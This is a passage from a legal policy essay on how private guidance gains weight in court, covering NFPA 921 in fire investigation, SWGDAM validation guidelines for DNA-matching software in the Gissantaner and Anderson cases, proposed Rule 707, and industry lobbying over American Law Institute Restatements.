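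Professional bodies endorsed NFPA 921 at different times. The National Association of Fire Investigators, the smaller of the two main membership organizations, called it the standard of care from the first edition. The Justice Department's 2000 report described it as a "benchmark" for expertise and recommended it for scene examinations. OSAC writes that the IAAI's leaders endorsed the guide that same year, but *The Damned in a Flashover State* dates the endorsement to 2013 and says the association did not go as far as calling it the standard of care. The two sources may be describing different statements. In 2003, the federal judge in *McCoy* called the guide the "gold standard".

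State officials also backed NFPA 921 after two Texas death penalty cases drew attention to bad arson evidence. In 2009, Craig Beyler reported to the Texas Forensic Science Commission that the investigators in those cases had fallen short of the standard of care in the guide's 1992 edition. One of the two fires happened in December 1991, before that edition came out. In 2010, Oklahoma's Senate urged courts and police to use NFPA 921, and the Texas fire marshal accepted similar recommendations in 2011.

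In 2016, OSAC added the 2014 edition to its national registry of forensic standards, and the 2017 edition had replaced it by 2021. The registry lists NFPA 921 as a guideline, so OSAC recommends its use but does not require it, and cannot enforce anything on the list. Beyler chaired the subcommittee that put the guide through the approval process. When OSAC announced the listing, he said that investigators and courts regarded the guide as "the standard of care". He is also the first-named author of OSAC's 2021 report, so these endorsements are less independent of one another than they look.

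OSAC states that courts have adopted NFPA 921 as the standard of care in a number of cases. "Standard of care" is a term from negligence law, and it also overstates the case law, since the decisions OSAC cites, including *Russell*, mostly concern whether an expert could testify. They show that the guide is a widely accepted benchmark for investigators.

West Virginia's highest court has declined to go even that far. Samuel Anstey, who was prosecuted for murder after his grandmother died from a 1994 fire, argued that advances in fire science undermined the case against him. In *Anstey v. Ballard* (2016), the court treated the guide's changes as marginal and, according to the law review article, would not follow the guide until the legislature recognized it. In Wisconsin, by contrast, Awe had won a new trial because of a single revision to the guide.

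### Why the investigators' resistance failed

Some investigators complained that the guide "took away their tools". Even after *Kumho Tire*, the NFPA received more than a hundred comments protesting the committee's plan to keep recommending the scientific method in the 2001 edition. Many asked for a "systematic approach" instead. Some complained that investigators would have to rebuild a house and burn it down again, so the committee kept the scientific method but added the sentence about testing a hypothesis by reasoning. Some investigators took that sentence as permission to keep relying on experience, and the committee wrote more detailed advice on reasoning for the 2004 edition.

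This history suggests that the people whom guidance constrains do not always control it. NFPA 921 constrained working investigators, but those who objected could not block the text or keep it out of court. However, one of the profession's two main associations had supported the guide from the beginning, so the dispute was partly between investigators who accepted fire science and those who relied on experience.

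Much of the pressure was financial. After paying for a fire, an insurer often sues the company whose product or work may have caused it, a practice called subrogation. OSAC describes these suits as a major source of business for private investigators. Both sides can afford experts, and each gains if the judge excludes the other's. In the Eighth Circuit cases, the manufacturers Canon and Lakewood defeated insurers' suits this way without a trial. Wealthy companies that stood to gain from the guide helped it prevail over incumbent experts, so its success is weaker evidence that guidance could prevail over those companies.

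Fire experiments helped too, although many came after the first edition. Federal agencies published full-scale burn tests in 1997, and later research examined how ventilation affects burn patterns. The old signs of arson are unreliable partly because of flashover, when a room gets so hot that nearly everything in it ignites at once. Flashover can leave heavy burning at floor level, far from where the fire began. In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences cited the guide as showing that many rules of thumb were false, but said burn patterns still needed much more research.

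The wrongful conviction cases showed the harm the old methods could do. In December 1991, a house fire in Corsicana, Texas, killed Cameron Todd Willingham's three children. Investigators saw crazed glass and puddle-shaped burns on the floor, and concluded that someone had poured a flammable liquid. A jury convicted Willingham in about an hour, and Texas executed him in 2004. Two years later, a review commissioned by the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, found that the arson evidence against him was invalid.

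In a Georgia murder case, prosecutors used twelve alerts by dogs trained to smell accelerants, none of them confirmed by a laboratory. The NFPA 921 committee feared that courts were building a body of law on such evidence, so while the appeal was pending it obtained an emergency amendment to the guide instead of waiting for the 1998 edition. Georgia's highest court noted the change when it overturned the conviction in 1997.

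Even so, OSAC finds that the guide has changed civil litigation much faster than criminal cases. It suggests that some criminal judges admit doubtful experts and let the jury choose between them because this makes an appeal less likely. Many defendants also cannot pay for their own expert, which probably matters at least as much. Wisconsin convicted Awe fifteen years after the guide's first edition, and the electrical engineer on his side had missed the faulty panel too.

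## Validation guidelines for DNA-matching software

The steps of DNA-matching software are harder to explain to a jury than those of a fire investigation, because the software performs hundreds of thousands of calculations and the vendor often keeps the code secret. A judge deciding whether to admit its results therefore wants to know whether anyone has tested it properly. SWGDAM's *Guidelines for the Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2015) is a leading American document on how to test it. SWGDAM, the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods, consists of about 50 scientists from crime laboratories in the United States and Canada. The FBI sponsors the group, but the group has no power to make law.

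### What the software calculates

Forensic scientists compare people at about twenty places in their DNA where a short sequence repeats. The number of repeats varies from person to person, and each variant is called an allele. Everybody has two alleles at each place, one from each parent. If a swab shows five alleles at one place, at least three people left DNA on it, but many combinations of people could have produced the same result. Tiny samples are harder to interpret because some of a person's alleles may not appear, and copying the DNA for analysis can create false ones.

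Probabilistic genotyping software sorts out such mixtures. With STRmix, a program developed by a New Zealand government institute, the process is roughly this:

1. The laboratory copies the DNA and produces a chart of peaks, whose heights reflect how much of each allele is present.
2. An analyst estimates how many people contributed and enters that number with the chart data.
3. The program tries out combinations of genetic profiles, scores how well each would explain the chart, and moves toward better ones. John Buckleton, one of its developers, compares this to the children's game of hot and cold.
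4. The program compares the suspect's profile with the weighted list of combinations and calculates a likelihood ratio.

The ratio compares two explanations of the same DNA results:

likelihood ratio = P(results if the suspect contributed) / P(results if an unknown person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1 favors neither explanation. A ratio of 1,000 means that the results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if he or she did not. Reading that ratio as odds of 1,000 to 1 that the suspect contributed is a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. To get those odds, a juror would have to multiply the ratio by the odds he or she would have given before hearing the DNA evidence. Suppose the ratio is 49 million, and the juror initially thought the suspect was no more likely to have left the DNA than any of ten million other people. The odds are then about five to one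 that the suspect left it. If other evidence already pointed to the suspect, the odds would be much higher.

The ratio also doesn't show how the DNA got onto the evidence. A person's DNA can end up on a gun because they shook hands with someone who later held it.

### What SWGDAM asked laboratories to test

Under the 2015 guidelines, a program should go through two rounds of tests. In developmental validation, the developer or a laboratory checks whether the method works and where it fails. In internal validation, each laboratory repeats much of this with samples from its own equipment before it uses the program in real cases. The main tests are:

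| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | How strongly the program supports people who did contribute to a mixture, and how often it misses them |
| Specificity | How often it wrongly supports people who did not contribute |
| Precision | How much the ratio changes when the same data goes through the program again |
| Accuracy | Whether the calculations match those done by hand or with another program, where such a comparison is possible |

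Laboratories should run these tests on mixtures like those in their casework, including degraded samples and samples with very little DNA. They should vary each person's share of the DNA, for instance from equal amounts to 1 part in 20, and deliberately enter the wrong number of contributors to see how the results change. The drafters want complex mixtures and people who contributed little DNA tested thoroughly, because these tests usually show where the software stops being reliable.

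The SWGDAM guidelines set no pass mark, such as a maximum rate of false matches, and no minimum number of samples. A laboratory "may determine that a study is not necessary". The guidelines don't require anyone outside the developer and the laboratory to test the software, or anyone at all to inspect its source code.

Ten years later, SWGDAM's *Guidelines for the Use of Probabilistic Genotyping with Autosomal STR Typing Results* (2025) turned from testing the software to using it. Laboratories must have written procedures for deciding which DNA results are good enough to analyze, and for checking the program's output against what the analyst expected. They must also estimate the number of contributors without looking at the suspect's profile. Assuming more contributors tends to raise the ratio for people who contributed nothing, and an analyst who knew the suspect's profile could, even unconsciously,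 choose the number that fits it best.

The guidelines use "must" and "shall" throughout, but a footnote on the first page says this wording "does not transform these guidelines into standards". If the guidelines conflict with the FBI's Quality Assurance Standards, the standards prevail.

Still, laboratories have practical reasons to follow the guidelines. The FBI's standards require internal validation, and the guidelines describe what that involves. According to the 2015 guidelines, results from DNA-matching software may go into the national DNA database if the laboratory has validated the program under both the standards and the guidelines.

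### Gissantaner in the trial court

In September 2015 Daniel Gissantaner, whose felony conviction barred him from possessing a gun, argued with his neighbors in Michigan about parking. One neighbor told the police that Gissantaner was armed. Officers found a pistol in a locked chest that belonged to another man in the house, who also had a felony conviction and held the only key. The case against Gissantaner rested almost entirely on DNA from the gun.

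The state police laboratory concluded that the sample contained DNA from three people. STRmix attributed 7 percent of the DNA to the smallest contributor, about as much as eight or nine cells contain. It calculated that the DNA results were 49 million times more likely if Gissantaner was that person than if he was not. He faced at least 15 years in prison.

The trial judge appointed two experts, and they disagreed. Michael Coble, a forensic geneticist, thought the laboratory had followed SWGDAM's guidelines and used the program correctly. Dan Krane, a biologist who runs a company that reviews DNA evidence, agreed that the method was sound in general but did not think the laboratory had shown that it worked on a sample like this one. The laboratory's validation summary did not identify the point at which analysts should stop trusting the results. The government then submitted more tests, but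 Krane found that they left out the likelihood ratios and the rates of false matches. Some of the tests used samples from old cases, so nobody knew for certain whose DNA they contained.

In *United States of America v. Daniel Gissantaner*, Neff (2019) excluded the DNA evidence. She noted that a 2016 report by a council of presidential science advisers had found STRmix and its main rival reliable for three-person mixtures only when the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA. The Michigan laboratory had been using STRmix in casework for only about three months when it ran the test.

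Neff gave SWGDAM's document little weight. She wrote that the United States had no standards for such software and that SWGDAM's recommendations were "merely guidelines". Nobody could audit a laboratory against them.

### The reversal

The government appealed immediately, as federal law allows when a judge excludes its evidence before trial. A defendant who loses the same argument usually has to wait until after conviction to appeal. This difference is one reason disputes about DNA-matching software reached the appeals courts faster than disputes about electronic discovery, and it may also have influenced which cases set the precedent.

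Forensic-evidence scholars filed a brief on testing and peer review. The trial judge had focused on the laboratory's failure to validate STRmix for samples as complex as Gissantaner's (Duke Law, 2020).

The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed her in March 2021. Sutton (2021), writing for the court in *United States v. Gissantaner*, found that STRmix satisfied each *Daubert* factor. Scientists can test the program by giving it mixtures whose contributors they know. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had discussed it. In a study of 300,000 people known not to be in a mixture, it correctly excluded 99.1 percent, and most of the mistakes involved low ratios, far below 49 million. More than 45 laboratories used it, including the FBI's.

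The court also held that Neff was wrong to fault the laboratory's internal validation, because both the laboratory and the FBI had carried one out. Even serious gaps in testing do not make a method untestable, and a jury can hear about them in cross-examination.

Sutton discussed SWGDAM's guidelines under the heading of error rates and "standards to lower" them. He suggested that the guidelines helped explain STRmix's low error rate, and noted that the Michigan laboratory had used them. The same text that the trial judge had dismissed as mere guidelines thus counted as standards on appeal.

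The appeals court has the better reading of the *Daubert* test. Under that test, courts consider whether standards control how people use a method, and the standards need not be enforceable. If only enforceable rules counted, NFPA 921 would not have helped courts to judge fire experts either. But guidelines can exist without a laboratory following them well, and SWGDAM's could have helped Gissantaner. In a two-person mixture of 1 part to 20, the smaller contributor supplies just under 5 percent of the DNA, so SWGDAM had expected laboratories to test contributors as small as the one on the gun. It had also told them to look for the software's limits, and Krane complained that the Michigan laboratory had not reported any.

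Coble and Krane could disagree about the same validation partly because the guidelines leave so much for each laboratory to decide. The guidelines set no pass mark, so they are easy to comply with, and a court that counts compliance in favor of the evidence may be giving credit for very little.

### How the guidelines became part of a standard

Neff's statement that no standards existed soon became outdated. In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published a standard for validating this kind of software. Lab Manager's *ASB Announces New Probabilistic Genotyping Standard* reports that the standard sets requirements for laboratories and came out of a consensus process.

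Much of the standard's content was not new. Coble, who had served on the group that proposed it, had told the Michigan court that the proposal was based on SWGDAM's guidelines and that a laboratory following them would have no trouble meeting it. A version of the standard posted by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the 2015 guidelines among the documents "indispensable" for applying it. SWGDAM had declined to call its guidelines a standard, but another body then used them to write one. By the next major appeal, the government could cite both the guidelines and the standard.

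### Anderson and the ratio of 11.5 trillion

Hunter Anderson was on parole in Pennsylvania when police found a gun in a bag that also held his ID. The state police laboratory found DNA from several people on the gun but could not say whether any of it was his. The laboratory sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company whose program, TrueAllele, competes with STRmix. TrueAllele calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion.

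Anderson's two software experts said that TrueAllele did not meet well-established principles of software engineering. In *United States v. Anderson*, Brann (2023) admitted the evidence anyway and called the Sixth Circuit's decision the most relevant precedent. Anderson pleaded guilty, kept his right to appeal the ruling, and received 78 months in prison. The Third Circuit upheld the ruling in March 2026. Bove wrote that the court agreed with substantially all of Sutton's points, so the Sixth Circuit's relaxed view of guidelines and developer testing now carries weight in a second region.

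Bove was more emphatic about standards than Sutton was. He called the existing standards "a hallmark of a reliable methodology" and named both SWGDAM's 2015 guidelines and the 2020 standard. The evidence that TrueAllele complied with the 2020 standard was a summary written by Cybergenetics. In its published self-assessment against that standard, the company lists its validation studies according to the tests in the 2015 guidelines, from which the standard grew. The company's summary was never tested by cross-examination because Anderson had pleaded guilty.

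The engineering standards that Anderson wanted the program to meet came from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Buckleton had told the Michigan court that the IEEE was the most commonly used standard-setting body in computer science, but that its standards were voluntary and that following them had once caused a bug in Excel. Bove took no position on whether these standards would improve the software. He also held that the prosecution had to show acceptance among scientists in forensic DNA work, but not among computer scientists.

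He worried that because software is now part of almost every science, a rule that included software engineers would have no obvious limit. That is a fair concern, but excluding them favors the field's own guidance. Crime laboratories use the software and also supply the members of the group that wrote the guidelines, and their acceptance of the software helps make it admissible. Software engineering, which has stricter practices, can be left out of the assessment.

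### What the error rates measure

The government presented two error rates for TrueAllele, one from a study and one specific to Anderson's case. In the 2014 study, done with Virginia's forensic laboratory, the program wrongly matched people 0.005 percent of the time, or one in 20,000. Mark Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics and testified for the government, estimated the error rate in Anderson's case at about one in 146 trillion. He put the rate for human analysts comparing DNA by eye at 2 to 6 percent.

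Nobody can run 146 trillion tests, so a figure like that has to come from a calculation. *Comment on Proposed SWGDAM 2025 Guidelines for Internal PGS Validation* (Perlin, 2025) describes how to calculate such rates from the likelihood ratios. It also states that the chance of a non-contributor getting a ratio of x or more is at most 1/x.

The limit follows from the definition of the ratio. Take every result that could arise if the suspect did not contribute, and weight each by its probability. The average likelihood ratio is then

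Σ P(result if not) × [P(result if so) / P(result if not)] = Σ P(result if so) = 1

At most one non-contributor in x can have a ratio of x or higher, because a larger share would push the average ratio for non-contributors above 1. The chance of a false match with a ratio of at least 11.5 trillion is therefore at most one in 11.5 trillion. Perlin's estimate of one in 146 trillion is well below that limit.

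The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the program's probabilities are correct. If the model is wrong about how DNA behaves in very small samples, or the code contains a mistake, the limit no longer holds, and the calculation does not reveal the problem. The calculation also leaves out contamination and mislabeled samples. Only tests on mixtures with known contributors can show how often the program and its operators get the answer wrong, so the Virginia figure is more informative than the mathematical limit. Bove cited both in concluding that the error rate was low.

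### Source code, and what happened in New York

Anderson also asked for TrueAllele's source code. Bove refused to order its release because, under *Daubert*, it matters only whether the other side can test a method. Anderson's lawyers had received the algorithm, which is the method the code is supposed to carry out, and a log of changes and bug fixes. They could use a computer running TrueAllele with about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university laboratory. Cybergenetics had also run the data through five other programs, which gave similar ratios.

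The defense relied on a software-industry average of six errors per thousand lines of code, but did not connect it to any fault in TrueAllele. One of its experts had seen TrueAllele's code under a confidentiality order in another case, *United States v. Ellis*. He said he had wanted more access than he got, but did not identify a specific error.

The weak step in the court's reasoning is treating the algorithm as a good substitute for the code. The presidential advisers' report, which Neff quoted, calls for scrutiny of "whether the methods are scientifically valid" and then of "whether the software correctly implements the methods", and access to the algorithm helps only with the first question.

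In 2016 a federal judge in Manhattan ordered New York City's medical examiner to let the defense examine the source code of the office's own DNA-matching program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. Nathaniel Adams, a software engineer who later testified for both Gissantaner and Anderson, found a function that dropped some data from the calculation in ways users would not necessarily have known about. The office defended the program, but it had already decided to replace it and switched to STRmix in 2017. The news organization ProPublica later persuaded the judge to make the code public.

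This does not show that TrueAllele has a similar problem. Agreement among six programs is good evidence that a serious bug did not produce the ratio in Anderson's case, although Cybergenetics ran the comparison itself. But many ordinary tests can miss a fault that appears only with unusual samples. Someone reading the code might notice such a fault, but SWGDAM's guidelines do not require anyone to read the code. A confidentiality order like the one in *Ellis* would protect the vendor's trade secrets with little burden on the prosecution.

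### Who does the testing

The government presented 42 validation studies of TrueAllele. Eight were peer-reviewed, and Perlin had co-authored seven of those. Bove thought this "of little consequence" because anonymous independent scientists had reviewed the papers. Sutton had taken the same view of STRmix, which had at least two studies by people unconnected to its development. He accepted that independent studies make a method more reliable but held that they are "not indispensable".

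Coble gave the Michigan court practical reasons for the shortage of independent studies. Journals want new findings, so few will publish another laboratory's routine validation. Crime laboratories have little time for research, and outside academics would have to buy the software and learn to use it. He pointed to a study that combined data from 31 laboratories as a good substitute.

Krane replied that almost everyone who had published on STRmix was either connected with its developers or financially committed to using it. A laboratory that has paid for a program and used it in hundreds of prosecutions has little reason to look for its faults. He added that independent studies were unlikely unless courts or government buyers insisted on them. The presidential advisers had also wanted studies by several groups unconnected with the developers.

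The critics have the stronger scientific argument. Peer reviewers examine an experimenter's methods, data and conclusions "on paper", in the words of an earlier case that Sutton quotes. They can catch a bad statistical test, but they do not normally rerun the software or see studies that the developer chose not to submit. A developer's co-authorship does not make a study wrong, and excluding every developer-run study would exclude most of the evidence about new software. A judge could still ask for at least one independent test on samples like the one in the case. The appeals courts' approach removes much of the incentive to pay for such a test, and the same problem would arise with outside testing of AI models.

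SWGDAM could have supplied the incentive instead, but its 2015 guidelines let the manufacturer do the developmental validation. The 2020 standard also lets the developer do it, and requires laboratories to validate the software internally as well.

### A complaint that the guidelines favor a rival

In early 2025 SWGDAM invited comments on new draft guidelines, *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*, which are far more detailed than the 2015 text. They cover how to set the program's parameters, test its accuracy and find its limits, with worked examples of studies. The draft uses "must" for mandatory elements, which may come from the FBI's standards, and "should" for good practice.

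On February 14, 2025, Cybergenetics published its objections. Perlin wrote that the draft was "centered on many issues that arise with validating" STRmix. The draft borrowed STRmix's vocabulary, such as "weights" for what he considers likelihoods. It devoted a good deal of space to calibrating the software for each laboratory and setting a threshold to separate real signals from noise. According to Perlin, TrueAllele needs neither, because it estimates the relevant quantities from the evidence in each case and uses all the data. He compared TrueAllele to a microscope or a spreadsheet, which a laboratory can use without internal validation.

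The last comparison is hard to accept, because a ratio of 11.5 trillion from a three- or four-person mixture is not easy to check by hand, as a spreadsheet's sums are. Perlin also suggests replacing some tests on known samples with distributions that TrueAllele calculates itself, which would make the program's own model part of the evidence that the model works. The company that sells TrueAllele has only one product, so it has a strong commercial reason to prefer guidelines that require less work from its customers.

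But the complaint has some basis. The draft spends several pages on thresholds and calibration before it reaches the accuracy tests. It does acknowledge that some programs need no calibration for each laboratory, so some studies may be necessary for one program but not for another. A judge who compares a laboratory's work with the final document could still mistake a missing calibration study for a defect. Guidance written around the leading product would then make its competitor look less reliable in court.

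The guidelines could favor STRmix even if its developer neither lobbied the drafters nor controlled the text. By 2019 about 45 American laboratories used STRmix and only about ten used other programs, so drafters from crime laboratories would naturally write about the software they knew. That bias would protect the incumbent product, as regulatory capture does.

Cybergenetics has not rejected SWGDAM's authority. In August 2025, it stated in *TrueAllele® Casework System Compliance* that its system complies with the guidelines SWGDAM issued that April. A vendor whose evidence goes to court can hardly ignore a document that judges treat as a benchmark, even if the vendor dislikes the next draft.

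SWGDAM also follows court opinions on the software. Its *July 2025 Semi-Annual Meeting Report* (2025) records a briefing for members on opinions about the weight and limits of probabilistic genotyping. The posted validation module still has a blank effective date. The accompanying overview, SWGDAM's *Validation Guidelines for DNA Analysis Methods* (2026), gives only the year, 2026.

### Proposed Rule 707

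The Federal Rules of Evidence may eventually address software evidence directly. In August 2025 the judiciary's rules committee published a proposed Rule 707, on machine-generated evidence, and took public comments until February 16, 2026. If a party offered a machine's output without an expert witness, the output would have to meet the same reliability requirements as expert testimony under Rule 702, with an exception for simple scientific instruments.

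Rule 707 is not in force as of December 2026. An amendment has to pass the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, before it goes to the Supreme Court and Congress, so the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

The proposed text would have changed little in Gissantaner or Anderson, because experts presented the DNA results in both cases and Rule 702 already applied. It would matter if a prosecutor tried to introduce a printout without calling anyone to explain it. The text does not specify how much testing is enough for any particular kind of software, so judges applying it would still have to look to documents like SWGDAM's.

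## Lobbying over the American Law Institute's Restatements

Cybergenetics objected to SWGDAM's draft because it knew judges would read the final version. Much larger industries have had the same reason to lobby the American Law Institute (ALI). Judges, lawyers and professors founded it in 1923 to make judge-made law clearer and simpler, and courts have cited its Restatements ever since. The founders also hoped to adapt the law "to the needs of life", according to a founding report quoted in the centennial history *The American Law Institute* (Gold and Gordon, 2023).

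The institute chooses its own members. For each Restatement, its president selects a reporter, usually a law professor, with the approval of the governing council. The reporter writes drafts with the help of expert advisers, the council reviews them, and the members vote on them at the annual meeting. A Restatement does not have to follow the rule that most states use, although under the institute's style manual, reporters should disclose and explain any departure. This freedom gives people a reason to lobby, because when state courts disagree, the reporter's choice may influence which rule the next court adopts.

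### Section 402A

In the early 1960s, a person injured by a defective product usually had to prove that the manufacturer was negligent or rely on a warranty, and technical rules defeated many warranty claims. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, instead makes commercial sellers strictly liable for injuries from unreasonably dangerous defects, meaning they are liable no matter how careful they were.

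The section had no legal force of its own. Pennsylvania's highest court adopted it in *Webb v. Zern* in 1966, and that one decision made a private text binding on every trial judge in the state. The section remains the basis of the state's product liability law, as Mundy (2023) explained in a later opinion for that court. The Sedona Principles have been cited more than 150 times, mostly by trial judges, but those citations have not made them binding.

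Scholars disagree about how far section 402A changed the law. The Yale law professor George Priest first described it as a radical scheme to make businesses insure their customers, which the section's reporter, William Prosser, had disguised as ordinary legal doctrine. Four years later, Priest called it a modest tidying-up of warranty law that activist courts had misused in the 1970s. John Goldberg, who wrote the chapter on injury law in Gold and Gordon's history, argues that Prosser went further than most existing cases, but that courts in New Jersey and California had already moved in the same direction. Goldberg adds that later studies found that strict liability made only a marginal difference to how often businesses lost.

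### The tobacco industry's meeting with Prosser

A comment to section 402A states that "good tobacco" is not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking may be harmful. In *Tobacco Industry Influence on the American Law Institute's Restatements of Torts*, Laposata, Barnes and Glantz use internal industry documents released through lawsuits to argue that cigarette companies quietly shaped the text. Prosser met tobacco lawyers in December 1961, while he was working on the section. In *New paper showing how the tobacco companies manipulated the American Law Institute*, a summary of the study, Glantz (2012) urges courts not to apply the Restatements in smokers' lawsuits and says the institute's conflict-of-interest rules are weaker than those of the National Academy of Sciences.

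The law professor Keith Hylton, who reviewed the study for Jotwell in 2013, found the evidence largely circumstantial and was not convinced that Prosser had given in to lobbying. Under section 402A, a product was defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. By the mid-1960s many smokers knew the risks, so Prosser could have reached the same conclusion without lobbying. Hylton did agree that lobbyists can influence a Restatement much more easily than a court.

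The documents show that the industry had access to Prosser and benefited from the final wording, but not that it controlled him, which capture would require. A rule requiring reporters to disclose such meetings would have let members and judges assess the comment for themselves. Limits on funding, such as Sedona's caps on sponsorship, would not have covered a private conversation.

### The 1998 design rule and Tincher

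The next version, the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, appeared in 1998. Its reporters, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, openly wanted to return claims about bad designs and missing warnings to a negligence standard. Under section 2(b), a person who sues over a product's design must generally prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Plaintiffs often have to pay an engineer to identify such a design.

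Critics thought section 2(b) favored manufacturers. One of them, Marshall Shapo, described the drafters as "a sounding board for essentially political discussion". The reporters maintained that existing case law supported the rule. Some state courts have since adopted it, while others, including Nevada's highest court, have refused.

Pennsylvania's courts had to choose in a case about a house fire. In June 2007 lightning struck near the home of Terrence and Judith Tincher, and their experts said that the current had punctured a flexible steel gas pipe made by Omega Flex. The pipe's wall was a hundredth of an inch thick, and the Tinchers compared it with black iron pipe, which is about ten times thicker. Omega Flex replied that flexible pipe resists corrosion and needs fewer joints where gas can leak, and that thickening the wall would remove most of these advantages. The jury found that Omega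 Flex had not been negligent but held it strictly liable and awarded the Tinchers almost $959,000.

Omega Flex had asked the trial judge to use the 1998 Restatement, and he refused because the state's highest court had not adopted it. In Castille (2014), in *Tincher v. Omega Flex, Inc*, that court declined to adopt it too. Under its own test, a plaintiff can prove a defect in either of two ways:

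- the danger is one that an ordinary consumer could not know about and would not accept;
- a reasonable person would conclude that the likelihood and seriousness of harm outweigh the cost of precautions.

Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Paradigm in Pennsylvania* reports that the court was concerned about applying one general principle to every product.

Manufacturers still gained something, because the court overruled a 1978 precedent that had kept negligence concepts out of strict liability cases. It also acknowledged that the 1998 Restatement had informed its thinking, and sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider Omega Flex's objections to the verdict. Saylor's separate opinion in *Tincher v. Omega Flex, Inc* (2014) would have adopted the 1998 approach.

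Pennsylvania adopted section 402A in 1966 without committing itself to later versions, so its judges read the new text and could reject it. Ontario's rule, by contrast, arguably refers litigants to whatever edition Sedona currently publishes.

### The Restatement of Liability Insurance

Liability insurers pay for their customers' legal defense and the damages those customers owe, up to a limit. They have lawyers in every state and are constantly in court, so they have good reason to read a draft Restatement on their business. According to Covington's *ALI Gives Final OK on Liability Insurance Guidelines* (2018), the liability insurance project began in May 2010 and went through nearly 30 drafts. The reporters were law professors Tom Baker and Kyle Logue, and their advisers came from universities, law firms and the insurance industry.

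The longest argument was about how to read an insurance policy. Under the traditional "plain meaning" rule, a court applies clear wording as it stands. Baker and Logue proposed only a presumption in favor of plain meaning. Under their proposal, if a policy excluded a type of damage in apparently clear words, a business could still use outside evidence, perhaps from the negotiations, to show that a reasonable policyholder would have understood the exclusion differently. In 2016 a member moved to restore the traditional rule, and several judges warned that the presumption would cause confusion. The motion failed, as Claims Journal's *The ALI Adopts Significant Portions of the ‘Restatement of the Law* (2016) reports.

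Insurers campaigned hard before the vote on the complete text, planned for May 2017. Two trade associations wrote letters asking for a delay (Insurance Journal, 2017). One of them, the American Insurance Association, paid Priest to review the draft. In a 28-page paper, he called it "strikingly pro-policyholder" and warned that it could make insurance harder to get. A defense lawyers' group complained that the drafters had created a new liability while admitting there was little case law on it. The National Council of Insurance Legislators, a group of state legislators, threatened to circulate a petition denouncing the Restatement for usurping their authority. Baker and Logue answered that their work had a solid legal basis and that the industry had not shown it would damage insurance markets. The day before the scheduled vote, the institute announced that the full draft would not go up for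 approval that year.

The text changed considerably over the following year. In *What's Next Now That The Restatement Of Liability Insurance Was Approved?*, Beverly (2018), whose law firm represents insurers, compares the versions.

| Issue | Earlier drafts | Final text, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear policy wording | Outside evidence can overcome its plain meaning. | Courts apply its plain meaning. |
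| An insurer wrongly refuses to defend a customer | It must cover the claim even if it had a valid reason not to pay. | It loses control of the defense. |
| An insurer asks a court whether it must pay, and loses | It pays the policyholder's legal fees. | It pays them only if state law or the policy says so. |
| The lawyer an insurer hires for a customer | The insurer is liable if the lawyer has too little malpractice insurance. | The insurer can be liable for choosing the lawyer carelessly. |

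The first three changes all helped insurers, and they brought the text closer to what most courts already did. But Baker said judges, who found the presumption too complicated, had persuaded the institute on plain meaning. The campaign gave the institute a reason to reconsider, but the judges may have convinced it on the merits. Policyholders' lawyers were also unhappy, and some complained that the text misstated the law on injuries that develop over many years.

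The members approved the Restatement on May 22, 2018. Beverly still called it "an advocacy piece". Her firm had set up a task force that kept a private database of courts' uses of the Restatement and offered to help insurers write briefs against it.

### State laws against the Restatement

After losing the vote, insurers turned to state legislatures. The law firm Robins Kaplan writes that the industry's main trade association worked to pass laws denying the Restatement recognition as an authority. Ohio became the first state to pass a law against an entire Restatement. Under *Section 3901.82* of the Ohio Revised Code, the Restatement "does not constitute the public policy of this state". The section also declares it unsuitable for notice, which presumably means judges should not treat it as an authority. North Dakota, Michigan and Arkansas passed similar laws.

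The Ohio law is the opposite of adoption by rule, because it names a private document in order to deny it authority. It doesn't ban any particular insurance rule, so an Ohio judge could presumably still rely on earlier Ohio cases to reach the same result as the Restatement. But a lawyer who cites the Restatement itself now starts at a disadvantage.

In 2019 Texas legislators considered a broader bill declaring that none of the institute's Restatements controls cases under Texas law. The American Tort Reform Association's *‘Highly Unusual’ Rehearing of Louisiana Case Raises Judicial Independence Concerns* (2020) claims that the institute hired a lobbyist to oppose the bill. The association, which represents businesses that want to limit injury suits, cites the hiring as proof that the institute has taken up advocacy. Read literally, the bill changed little, since no Restatement controls a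 case until a court adopts it.

The insurers' supporters have a serious argument. In 2015 Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Restatement drafters had stopped describing the law and had begun to "set forth their aspirations for what the law ought to be". The institute partly concedes the point. *Examining the Restatement of the Law, Liability Insurance*, posted on the institute's blog, The ALI Adviser, says that the text may in a few places state a "better rule" to move the law. A judge who relies on a Restatement without checking may therefore mistake a proposal for settled law.

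But a law that rejects the whole Restatement also rejects sections that help insurers. According to the American Law Institute's *Midwest Supreme Courts Adopt ALI Work* (2025), Indiana's highest court adopted section 26 in *Baldwin v. Standard Fire Insurance Company*. The insurer's policy covered up to $100,000 per accident, which was not enough for everyone who was hurt. The insurer rejected one motorist's demand for $50,000, paid the full $100,000 into court and named all the possible claimants. The motorist later settled with the insurer's customers for $700,000, took over their claims against the insurer and accused it of bad faith. The insurer won because section 26 gives a safe harbor to insurers that act this way. The court said the section captured principles already present in Indiana cases.

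### Schwartz and Scott's model of private legislatures

More than twenty years earlier, the law professors Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott had tried to predict when lobbying would succeed. In *The political economy of private legislatures* (1995), they argued that the institute works like a legislature, so its procedures affect the rules it produces. Their main evidence came from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on business transactions that the institute writes with the Uniform Law Commission for states to enact.

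The argument distinguishes precise rules from vague standards. "File the form within 20 days" is a precise rule, while "act reasonably" is a vague standard that leaves the decision to a judge. The model runs roughly as follows:

1. A small group of experts drafts the text. They know the subject well and usually want more change than the average member does.
2. The members vote. Few of them specialize in the subject, and the annual meeting spends at most a day and a half on it. The model assumes that they have little reason to study it further.
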